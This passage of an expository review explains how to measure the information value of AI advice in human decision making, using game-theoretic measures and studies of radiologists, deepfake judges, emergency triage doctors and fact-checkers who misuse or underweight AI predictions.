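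Game theorists call the first term *swap regret*, the most a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows that it equals the payoff gained by recalibrating. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%, and earns one point each day that choice matches the weather, would be wrong every day. An agent who knew the forecaster's record would be right every day, so the optimization loss is one point per day and the belief loss is zero. Under squared error, the same forecasts have an optimization loss of only about 0.25.

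## How much each signal adds

Belief loss measures how much information is missing from people's decisions, but not which signals could supply it. To identify them, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the rational agent one more signal and recalculate the benchmark.

### Two measures of value

The *information value* of a signal V is what the rational agent gains by seeing it, compared with knowing only the prior probabilities:

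Information value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

In the hundred cases, the AI's recommendation raises the benchmark from 50 to 76, so it is worth 26 points. The human's recommendation is worth 22.

A hospital that already employs doctors has a different question, which is how much a model would add to what the doctors know. The *complementary information value* of V over an agent's decisions b measures this:

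Complementary information value of V over b = R(b, V) − R(b)

The agent can be a person, an AI or a team. R(b) is the calibrated score from the previous section, so if a doctor's errors are consistent enough for calibration to correct, they don't make a new signal look more valuable.

The AI's recommendation has a complementary value of 4 over the human's, because the two together give 76 and the human's alone gives 72. The human's recommendation has a complementary value of zero over the AI's.

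### Inferring what people used from what they decided

Guo and colleagues assume that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. Someone who looks at the sky before leaving home takes an umbrella more often on cloudy days, so an agent who sees only the umbrella learns something about the clouds.

If a person makes the best possible use of V and has no other information, V has no complementary value over their decisions. The decisions already achieve R(V), and an agent who sees both the decisions and V can't do better.

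A signal can have a low complementary value even when the person has ignored it. According to Guo and colleagues, a low value means either that the signal is worth little for the decision or that the agent has already used it, or something equivalent. But consider the person who follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, regardless of the kind of case, and gets 75 right. Their final answers are right in 40 of the 50 cases of kind P and 35 of the 50 of kind Q. An agent who sees only these answers and the kind of case would leave every answer unchanged, so the kind adds nothing, even though the person ignored it completely. To use the kind, the agent would also need to know what the human and the AI each recommended.

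A high value can also mislead, because yes/no answers may be too coarse to record what someone knew. The person in the previous section who follows the AI in every disagreement gets 76 right. With only this person's yes/no answers, a researcher would find that the human's recommendation and the kind of case together add 8 points. With the confidence reports as well, the researcher would find that these two signals add nothing, because the person's confidence already reflected both.

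### Complements, substitutes and Shapley values

The table gives the benchmark for every combination of signals in the hundred cases.

| Signals the agent sees | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Kind of case | 50 |
| Human's recommendation | 72 |
| Human's recommendation and kind | 72 |
| AI's recommendation | 76 |
| AI's and human's recommendations | 76 |
| AI's recommendation and kind | 76 |
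| All three | 84 |

An agent who has the AI's recommendation and learns the kind of case still follows the AI in both kinds, because the AI is right in 43 of the 50 cases of kind P and 33 of the 50 of kind Q. An agent who learns the human's recommendation instead also follows the AI, which is right in 22 of the 40 disagreements. So neither signal alone adds anything to the AI's recommendation, but together they add 8 points. The kind of case indicates whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right when they disagree, which helps only an agent who knows that they disagree.

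In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) borrow two terms from the economics of goods to describe how signals affect each other's value. Signals are *substitutes* if each is worth less once the agent has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds tend to be substitutes for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because neither is closely related to rain on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close.

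For an agent who already has the AI's recommendation, the human's recommendation and the kind of case are complements. The two recommendations are substitutes, because the human's is worth 22 points alone but nothing to an agent who has the AI's. Guo and colleagues give an extreme example of complements, in which two fair coins are tossed and the state is whether they differ. Seeing one coin is worthless, but seeing both reveals the state.

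Complements make it hard to say how much of the value belongs to each signal. Guo and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation. It is the average of what a signal adds over all the orders in which the agent could receive the signals. Starting from the AI's recommendation, there are two orders:

- if the human's recommendation comes first, it adds 0 and the kind then adds 8
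- if the kind comes first, it adds 0 and the human's recommendation then adds 8

Each signal therefore has a Shapley value of 4. If the agent starts from the human's recommendation instead, the AI's recommendation adds 4 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, for an average of 8. The kind adds 0 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, for an average of 4. Shapley values always add up to the total, here 12.

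The gain from acquiring a signal depends on which other signals the decision-maker already has, so a signal with a Shapley value of 4 may not add 4 points for everyone. For example, a hospital that has only the AI's recommendation gains nothing from recording the kind of case unless it also asks its doctors.

Exact Shapley values require a benchmark for every combination of signals, or 128 benchmarks for seven signals. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest adding whichever signal gives the largest gain at each step and crediting it with that gain. This shortcut doesn't always rank signals as the Shapley value does, even when each signal adds less the more of the others the agent has, although they state that it does in that case. Suppose three identical signals are worth 10 points, whether the agent has one of them or all three, and a fourth signal always adds 9. The shortcut ranks one of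 the identical signals first, although its Shapley value is only about 3.3 and the fourth signal's is 9. The shortcut also fails with complements, which are signals that add more together than separately. In the hundred cases, neither of the other two signals adds anything by itself to the AI's recommendation, so whichever is added first gets no credit and the other gets all 8 points.

The same difficulty affects anyone choosing which signals to buy. Chen and Waggoner show that when signals are substitutes, efficient methods can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value achievable within a fixed budget. When signals are complements, no method can guarantee any fraction of that value without checking an enormous number of combinations.

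### When the payoff function is uncertain

All these values depend on the payoff function. Suppose that in the hundred cases a correct yes earns 5 points and a correct no earns 1, as might be appropriate if yes means a serious disease. The best answer is then yes whenever the probability of yes exceeds one in six, or about 17%. When the AI recommends no, the probability of yes is still 24%, so an agent who sees only the AI's recommendation always answers yes and scores 250. An agent who sees only the human's recommendation also always answers yes and scores 250, because the probability of yes is still 28% when the human recommends no.

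When both recommend no, the probability falls to 10%. An agent who sees both recommendations can answer no in those 30 cases, which earns 27 points instead of 15 and brings the total to 262. The two recommendations are complements under this payoff function, because neither adds points alone and together they add 12. They were substitutes when every correct answer earned one point. Chen and Waggoner find that, apart from trivial cases, signals are not substitutes for every decision problem.

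A researcher often can't say exactly how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, and doctors may weigh the two differently for different patients. Blackwell's ordering doesn't require these weights, because it ranks one signal at or above another only when it is at least as valuable under every payoff function. For instance, the probability of disease is always 24% or 76% given the AI's recommendation, and 28% or 72% given the human's. Adding random noise to the AI's recommendation could make it exactly as informative as the human's, so the AI's is at least as valuable whatever the payoffs.

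Other pairs of signals have no such ranking. For example, a test might flag 20 of the 50 cases where the answer is yes and none where it is no. An agent with only this test gets 70 cases right, fewer than the 76 it gets with the AI. But if a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the agent should answer yes only when the probability of yes exceeds 80%. The AI's recommendation never raises the probability that far, so it is worthless here, while the test is still useful.

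Nobody can check every payoff function one by one. Fortunately, when there are only two states, it is enough to check a simple family called *V-shaped scoring rules*. Guo and colleagues credit this result to Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Each rule has a threshold μ, and the payoff depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below it. In effect, the person chooses between two actions. If p is the probability of yes and μ is at most one half, the best expected payoff is

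1/2 + |p − μ| / (2(1 − μ))

This forms a V when plotted against p, with its lowest point at μ, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions. For thresholds above one half, the rule is the mirror image. A threshold of one half gives ordinary accuracy. With a threshold of one in six, a missed disease counts five times as much as a false alarm.

The reason this check suffices takes three steps.

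1. In any decision problem with two states, the expected payoff of each action is a straight line when plotted against p. The rational agent always picks the highest line, so its payoff is a series of straight segments that bends upwards wherever the best action changes. A doctor who can discharge, test or treat has at most two such bends.
2. Any curve of this shape is the sum of one straight line and several Vs, one for each bend, each multiplied by a positive number. A smooth curve, like the one for squared error, needs infinitely many Vs.
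3. The straight line contributes the same amount whichever signal the agent sees, because the probabilities after seeing a signal always average out to the prior. So the difference in value between two signals is a weighted sum of their differences under the V-shaped rules. If one signal is at least as good under all of those, it is at least as good under every payoff function.

To rank signals by what they add to people's decisions, the researcher repeats the check with those decisions included. The two rankings can differ. For someone who already has both recommendations, seeing the AI's again adds nothing, while knowing the kind of case adds 8 points, even though the AI's recommendation alone is more informative than the kind of case alone.

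### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston teaching hospital. The state was whether the patient had a heart problem, judged from two blood tests with age-dependent cut-offs. They fine-tuned five image models on 12,228 X-rays and used another 12,229 to estimate the joint distribution. The payoff was 1 minus the squared error.

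A written report is hard to use as a decision in this calculation, so a rule-based program labeled each one positive, negative or uncertain. The total available information was what an agent could learn from this label and the predictions of all five models.

Every model added at least 20% of the total information value to the radiologists' labels, which Guo and colleagues see as a reason to give radiologists an AI. The labels also added some information value to every model, which the researchers see as a reason to look for information missing from the models' training data.

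The first result probably overstates what the models would add for a real radiologist. A report may describe an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs in some detail, and much of that detail is lost when the program reduces the description to one of three labels. Some of the information the models appear to add could therefore already be in the radiologist's report. The second result is more secure because it holds even though the labels leave out so much.

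VisionTransformer was slightly more informative than the other models, and Inception v3 was slightly less informative. Guo and colleagues tested this under V-shaped rules with thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, and the order held at every threshold. A hospital could therefore choose between these models without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is. But the differences were small, so the order could change with another sample of patients.

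### Deepfake videos

The second application uses an experiment by Groh, Epstein, Firestone and Picard (2022), in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or manipulated by AI. Participants reported a probability, saw the prediction of a model that was right about 65% of the time on other videos, and could then revise their answer. Guo and colleagues again used squared error. They treated the three sets of judgements (unaided, assisted and the AI's) and the seven yes/no features mentioned earlier, such as a flickering face, as the available information.

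| Judgements | Share of the available information value |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the AI's prediction | about 15% |
| People after seeing it | about 30% |
| The AI | about 65% |

The assisted participants saw the AI's prediction and could have reached 65% by copying it. Their answers contained less than half as much information as the prediction. Recalibrating the answers wouldn't help, because these figures already assume an ideal reader. Guo and colleagues see this as further evidence that people are bad at telling when an AI is right.

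Part of the gap may come from pooling many people's answers, while the AI's answers all come from a single source. If the ideal reader knew who gave each answer, the figures for people would probably be higher.

The method can identify a particular clue that people missed, such as a flickering face. Flickering added more to people's judgements than to the AI's. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, used Shapley values and found that, of the seven features, flickering added the most to unaided people's judgements and the least to the AI's. The AI's predictions therefore seem to reflect flickering, or something that goes with it, while people mostly missed it.

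Seeing the AI's prediction only partly made up for this. Flickering added a little less to people's judgements afterwards, but still far more than it added to the AI's. The other features added about as much as before. This is unsurprising, since people saw only a probability, with nothing to direct them to flickering. The presence of a person with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's judgements, which suggests that people's answers depended on it more than the AI's did. The label is subjective, and Guo and colleagues caution against drawing causal or demographic conclusions from it.

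### Do experts know something the algorithm doesn't?

The swapping test described earlier, from Alur and colleagues (2023), checks only whether experts know anything beyond the recorded features. Their data covered 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. About 42% had an adverse outcome, meaning they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. The table compares the doctors with simple rules based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23.

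| Who is admitted | Accuracy | Share admitted, adverse outcome | Share admitted, no adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 55% | 99% | 76% |
| Score above 1 | 60% | 98% | 67% |
| Score above 2 | 66% | 97% | 57% |
| Score above 7 | 79% | 73% | 16% |

The doctors look poor on accuracy because they admitted almost everyone who might be in danger. To test whether they knew something the score left out, Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine of its inputs. In most pairs, swapping the two decisions would not change how many were correct, because the doctors treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. In the remaining 44 pairs, the doctors got both decisions right in 42 and both wrong in 2, which would be extremely unlikely if they had used only the nine inputs. They may have known, for example, whether a patient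 was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which the score does not include.

Admission might also have affected the outcome, because admitted patients can more easily get urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on that treatment, and that they counted readmissions among patients sent home. These points reduce the problem but may not remove it.

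### Using what experts know

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a way to find where experts' extra information can be used. It sorts cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Formally, within each group the covariance between the outcome and any such algorithm's prediction is at most a small number α. If the expert's judgement is strongly linked to the outcome within a group, it contains information that those algorithms don't capture.

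They prove that fitting a straight line to the expert's judgement within each group gives a squared error at least

4c² − 2α

lower than that of any algorithm of the chosen type, where c is the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome. If the two are unrelated, the fitted line ignores the expert. Suppose the outcome and the expert's answer are each yes half the time, and the expert is right in 75% of a group's cases. Then c is 0.125, and with α close to zero the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

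The paper tests this on 500 chest X-rays with eight leading algorithms for detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority opinion of five radiologists served as the true state, and three other radiologists acted as the experts. Overall, the experts and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms predicted the disease for 148 patients (29.6%), some of whom were healthy. The three experts correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those healthy patients.

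On this basis, the paper reports that radiologists outperformed every algorithm on nearly 30% of patients. That is true by its correlation measure, but the radiologists also missed some sick patients whom the algorithms caught. The published percentages correspond to 106 sick patients and 42 healthy ones, so readers can count the correct answers.

| Who judges the 148 patients | Sick, correctly identified | Healthy, correctly identified | Total correct |
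|---|---|---|---|
| Every algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

If every correct answer counts equally, two of the radiologists would add one correct answer each and the other would add nothing. Their knowledge adds much more if a false alarm is worse than a missed case, and nothing if a missed case is worse. The radiologists who defined the true state saw the same images, so some of this knowledge may just be habits that radiologists share.

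In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the patients with bleeding and divided them into seven groups that simple decision trees couldn't separate further. The doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups. But on 724 patients set aside for testing, using the decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

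Alur and colleagues also consider rules that admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctor. One rule leaves the decision to the doctor in only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of patients who go on to have an adverse outcome and 53.6% of the others, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors on the same patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 does almost as well (97% and 57% in the full sample) without consulting a doctor. Both rules admit less than the 99% of patients with adverse outcomes that clinical guidelines expect, as they point out for their own rule.

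### Knowledge that never changes a decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) explains why real expertise can add so little. A person's opinion improves a decision only if it can move the probability of the state across the threshold where the best action changes. In the hundred cases, when the AI recommends yes, the probability of yes is 76%. It rises to 90% if the human agrees and falls to 55% if the human disagrees. The human's opinion is informative, and under squared error it would be worth about 0.03 per case. But yes is the best answer at all three probabilities, so the opinion produces no extra correct answers.

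Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the AI-only action after hearing the person's opinion. Like the V-shaped check, the proof uses the fact that the probabilities after hearing the opinion average out to the probability before it. Keeping the same action therefore leaves the expected payoff unchanged, so any gain must come from cases where the action changes.

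An experiment used an image classifier and five radiologists, who each judged 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. The radiologists' answers improved the classifier's predictions considerably on average. With a decision threshold of one half, the answers that improved the prediction most also tended to be the most useful for the decision, with an average correlation of 0.48. With a threshold of five in six, where a false alarm counts as five times as bad as a miss, the answers never changed the best action for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition.

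This matters when radiologists have time to review only some of the X-rays. With a threshold of one half and time to review 10% of them, choosing the X-rays where a review was most likely to improve the decision gained 0.088 points per X-ray. Choosing those where a review was most likely to improve the prediction gained 0.046, slightly more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. With a threshold of five in six, no method gained more than about 0.003.

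Shah and colleagues include Guo and colleagues' work among studies that test only whether people have extra predictive information. This criticism is unfair to the definition of complementary information value, which is a difference in payoff and is zero if no action changes. It is a stronger criticism of the X-ray and deepfake figures, because both use squared error, which gives some value to any change in probability. Guo and colleagues report the check over other payoff functions only for the X-rays. A website that removes a video only when it is almost certainly fake might gain very little from teaching its moderators to notice a flickering face.

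## When AI advice helps and when it harms

Complementary information value measures how much information an AI's advice could add to a person's decisions. The advice's actual effect also depends on how the person uses it, and people sometimes decide worse with advice than without it. Amin and colleagues prove a formula for when this happens, then use a simple model to show how the result depends on the AI's quality and on how much of its information the person already has.

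### New information minus misuse

Let H be everything the person knows before seeing the advice, and A the AI's signal. Amin and colleagues measure performance as a loss, so lower is better. Their theorem is

loss of person alone − loss of person with AI = marginal value − misuse penalty

The *marginal value* is what an ideal agent who already has H would gain from A. The *misuse penalty* is the average distance between the ideal agent's answer and the person's. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

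With squared error, the proof takes a few lines. Let m = E[θ | H, A] be the ideal agent's estimate and b the person's. Then

E[(θ − b)²] = E[(θ − m)²] + E[(m − b)²]

The cross term 2E[(θ − m)(m − b)] vanishes because, for any given H and A, the errors θ − m average out to zero while m − b stays the same. An equation of the same form holds for h = E[θ | H], the best estimate without advice:

E[(θ − h)²] = E[(θ − m)²] + E[(m − h)²]

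Subtracting one from the other gives

E[(θ − h)²] − E[(θ − b)²] = E[(m − h)²] − E[(m − b)²]

The terms on the right are the marginal value and the misuse penalty. So advice helps if the person's final estimate is closer to the ideal estimate than the best unaided estimate was.

The theorem covers every *Bregman loss*. To construct one, take a smooth curve φ that bends upwards everywhere and draw its tangent at the reported value d. The loss is the height of the curve above that tangent at the true value y:

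D(y, d) = φ(y) − φ(d) − φ′(d)(y − d)

With φ(x) = x², this is squared error. Logarithmic loss also has this form, but accuracy doesn't. For accuracy, one can still define the penalty as the benchmark minus observed performance. In the hundred cases, the human alone gets 72 right and the benchmark with the AI is 84, so the AI's marginal value is 12 points. The person who scores 75 gains 3 of these points and misses the other 9. But the distance between two answers no longer determines the penalty. Answering no instead of yes lowers expected accuracy by 2 percentage points when the probability of yes is 51%, and by 98 points when it is 99%.

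The theorem has a more important limitation. Its "person alone" already makes perfect use of H, which real people rarely do. If the unaided person also makes mistakes, the formula becomes

realised gain = marginal value + misuse before advice − misuse after advice

The person from the earlier example, who always reports 90% for the answer they favour, has an average squared error of 0.25, although their signals would allow 0.16. If an AI tells them only what those signals imply and they copy it, their error falls by 0.09 even though the AI has no new information. Under the original theorem, this is no gain because the baseline is already 0.16.

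This matters for experiments because they compare advised people with real unaided ones. *X-Raying Experts* (Shreekumar, 2024), for example, decomposes the predictable mistakes that radiologists make. Some of the benefit of an AI adviser could come from correcting such mistakes.

### What agreement is worth

Amin and colleagues give an example in which an AI's advice helps a doctor far more than you would expect from the AI's performance alone. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't.

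Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them and 9,990 healthy people, so someone the doctor flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of someone the AI flags. But if their errors are unrelated, both flag 490 of the sick and only about 100 of the healthy, so someone flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, neither flag alone justifies it, but together they identify almost half of the people who need treatment.

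The result depends on the doctor's and the AI's errors being unrelated. Suppose both work from the same scan, and the AI also flags half of the healthy people whom the doctor flags. Together they then flag 490 sick people and 4,995 healthy ones, so someone flagged by both has only a 9% chance of disease. A doctor who still treats the AI as an independent second opinion would put the chance at 83% and start treatment. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

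### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues study this mistake with a model in which the state is a number and the loss is squared error. The world contains many cues, each equal to the true number plus its own normally distributed noise. The person and the AI each average the cues they have. The *precision* of an average is one divided by the variance of its error, so it rises in proportion to the number of cues. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τH that of the person's information and τA that of the AI's.

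The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. An ideal agent can subtract the part of the AI's answer that repeats the person's information. What remains is new information with precision

τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH)

The agent's loss is then 1 / (τ₀ + τH + τ̃). A person with correlation neglect knows how precise the AI is but ignores the overlap. They weight the AI's answer as if all of its precision were new, and their loss is

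1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The table shows two cases, both with a prior precision of 1 and a human precision of 4. In these examples, each cue has a precision of 0.1, so the person has 40 cues.

| | AI with 40 cues, 20 shared | AI with 10 cues, 9 shared |
|---|---|---|
| AI precision | 4 | 1 |
| Overlap | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Loss of person alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Loss of AI alone | 0.200 | 0.500 |
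| Loss with ideal use of advice | 0.158 | 0.1995 |
| Loss with correlation neglect | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| Marginal value | 0.042 | 0.0005 |
| Misuse penalty | 0.003 | 0.017 |

The mistake hardly matters with the stronger AI, whose advice helps a lot, but advice from the weaker AI does harm. The person counts nine of their 40 cues twice, although these are no better than the other 31, and gains only one new cue. The advice also makes them more confident, because they think their loss has fallen to 1/6 (about 0.167) when it has risen to 0.217.

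Part of the problem is that the AI mixes old and new evidence in a single number. If the stronger AI instead reported the average of its 20 new cues, the loss would be 1/7, or 0.143, which is lower than an ideal agent can achieve with the mixed number. The person with correlation neglect would do as well as the ideal agent, because the AI's report would no longer overlap with the person's own evidence.

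### Who should decide?

Under correlation neglect, the person alone, the person with the AI or the AI alone may have the lowest loss. Amin and colleagues call these outcomes impairment, complementarity and automation, and derive the conditions for each. Advice helps the person if

τA > (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is at most one half, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so even a very weak AI helps. The AI alone does better than the person with the AI if

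2λτA(τ₀ + τA) > τH(τ₀ + τH + τA)

Complementarity is impossible once the overlap reaches 1/2 + τH / (2(τ₀ + τH)), which is 0.9 in the example. The table gives the ranges of AI precision for the same person.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | below 10.7 | above 10.7 |
| 0.5 | never | below 6.2 | above 6.2 |
| 0.75 | below 2.5 | 2.5 to 4.6 | above 4.6 |
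| 0.9 or more | below 4 | never | above 4 |

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. If people used AI advice ideally, leaving them out would never be better, so on this view only their mistakes make automation attractive.

Their model doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the cues available to an AI limit its precision. Suppose the AI has access to 50 cues, and the person knows 25 of these plus 15 that the AI can't access, such as what a doctor notices during an examination. The overlap is 0.5. Even if the AI uses all 50 cues, its precision is 5, which is below the threshold of 6.2. The AI alone has a loss of 0.167, while the person with the AI has a loss of 0.150. So the person remains useful here however well the AI uses its data, even though they neglect the overlap.

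A second claim is that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, and so depends on the field of work rather than the model. The argument is that if an AI picks up cues at random from those available to it, the share of its cues that the person already knows settles at the share of all the available cues that the person knows. Amin and colleagues accept that overlap would change if AI gained access to new kinds of data or people changed what they pay attention to.

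Random sampling is a strong assumption, because a model trained on doctors' reports might first learn the cues that doctors mention. If the person already knew all of the model's first 20 cues and none of its next 20, the overlap would fall from 1 to 0.5 as the precision rose from 2 to 4. The model would harm the person in the example at 20 cues and help at 40.

People may also use their own information differently once they see the AI's. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't see. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions as well as the history, this relationship reversed. This can count as misuse under the theorem, since the history was still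 available. The model of shared cues can't represent it, because it assumes that people always use all of their own cues.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how experts combine an AI's information with their own. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged past cases from Stanford's hospital system. They always saw the chest X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the clinical history and the predictions of CheXpert, an image model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. For each medical condition, the radiologists reported the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

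Comparing a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the AI is difficult, because the radiologist may remember the case. The researchers therefore used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each saw 60 patients once, 15 with each combination of information.
- 33 judged the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between repeats.
- 35 judged 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

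Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and its surroundings.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. The AI's advice helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. A Bayesian who knew the joint distribution would not do worse with the advice in either situation.

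To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule for how radiologists combine the two sources. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds with AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without AI

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A Bayesian would set both b and d to 1 and count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The best-fitting rule had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it treated the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's. Statistical tests rejected the versions that accounted for the dependence. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also neglected the overlap between its information and their own.

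Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20%, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. With these weights, the radiologist reports about 30%. If the AI's prediction adds no evidence beyond what the radiologist has already considered, the correct answer is still 20%. If its evidence is entirely new, the correct answer is 50%. The same weights therefore make the radiologist adjust too much when the advice is redundant and too little when it is new.

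Agarwal and colleagues sorted the judgements by how neglecting the overlap would affect a person who otherwise updates correctly. The table shows how the average error changed when radiologists saw the AI's predictions. The error is the distance between the reported probability and the specialists' verdict of 0 or 1.

| Effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of judgements | Observed change in error | Change for a Bayesian |
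|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighting the rows by their shares gives an observed change in error of almost exactly zero. The Bayesian reduces error by about 0.077, roughly a third of the radiologists' average error of 0.22. In the theorem's terms, misuse cancelled nearly all the value of the advice.

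Probably only part of the missed gain is due to the AI, though. The simulated Bayesian also accounts for how reliable each radiologist's own reports are, so some of its advantage may come from correcting mistakes they made without advice. The fitted rule is also an incomplete explanation. It predicts the right sign in every row, but in the first row it predicts an improvement of only 0.018, while the radiologists improved by 0.095.

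Underweighting the AI and neglecting the overlap can partly offset each other. In the model of shared cues, suppose the person gives each of the AI's cues 30% of the weight they give their own, which is close to the ratio of the radiologists' estimated weights. With the weak AI that shares nine of its ten cues, the loss falls from 0.217 to 0.200, and the harm almost disappears. With the stronger AI, the loss rises from 0.160 to 0.171. Persuading people to trust an AI more without teaching them about the overlap could therefore help with one system and do harm with another.

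Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested a different remedy in an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. Developers could train an AI to focus on information that people aren't already using, even if this makes it less accurate on its own. The overlap between the AI's information and radiologists' would then depend on how developers train the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculate who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists were Bayesians, they should see the prediction in every case they are involved in, which would be 79% of cases when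 a missed diagnosis costs $10,000. Amin and colleagues compare only arrangements that apply to every case, so their model does not consider dividing cases this way.

### Fact-checkers and a shortcut for choosing a policy

Fitting a rule like the radiologists' requires detailed data and many assumptions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a shortcut for yes/no tasks. They measure V(x), how often people are right when they see an AI's estimate x of the probability of yes. If the AI's estimates are calibrated, following them is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone wherever this probability exceeds V(x). A Bayesian's V(x) would never fall below it, so any shortfall is evidence that people are misusing the AI's advice.

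The shortcut assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, and not on how the AI arrived at x or phrased its message. This can fail when the person and the AI share information. In an extreme example, they have exactly the same information. If the AI reports 50% because that information favors neither answer, the person can only guess and is right half the time. But suppose the information always settles the answer, yes and no are equally common, and the AI sends the same vague message in both cases. The message again implies 50%, but the person already knows the answer and is always right.

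Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on online participants who judged whether statements were true. The AI assessments came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They estimated V(x) in one experiment and used it to predict people's accuracy under five policies in another. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The assumption therefore worked well enough here, although people's own information wasn't fully independent of the AI's.

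When people had to make every decision, they were significantly more accurate with the AI's assessment than without it. This differs from the result for radiologists, possibly in part because people's unaided assessments overlapped little with the AI's. Among statements with the same true answer, the correlation between the two was only 0.13 to 0.20. Participants also learned the true answer after each statement, which may have helped them use the advice.

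The fact-checkers still followed the AI too little when it was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's assessment. Leaving out the assessment made almost no difference, much as in the radiology study. But the two groups underused the AI for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI's assessments about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information, while the radiologists weighted their own judgement about correctly and gave the AI's far too little weight. Telling people how accurate the AI is might therefore help radiologists but not fact-checkers.

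Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This fits the prediction that automation becomes the better choice as AI improves, at least for amateur fact-checkers. But the researchers ran no new experiment with people and assumed that V(x) would stay the same. If the newer model is unsure mainly about statements that people also find difficult, people would do worse on those statements than the estimate implies, and the case for automation would be stronger.

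## Using information value to choose models and explanations

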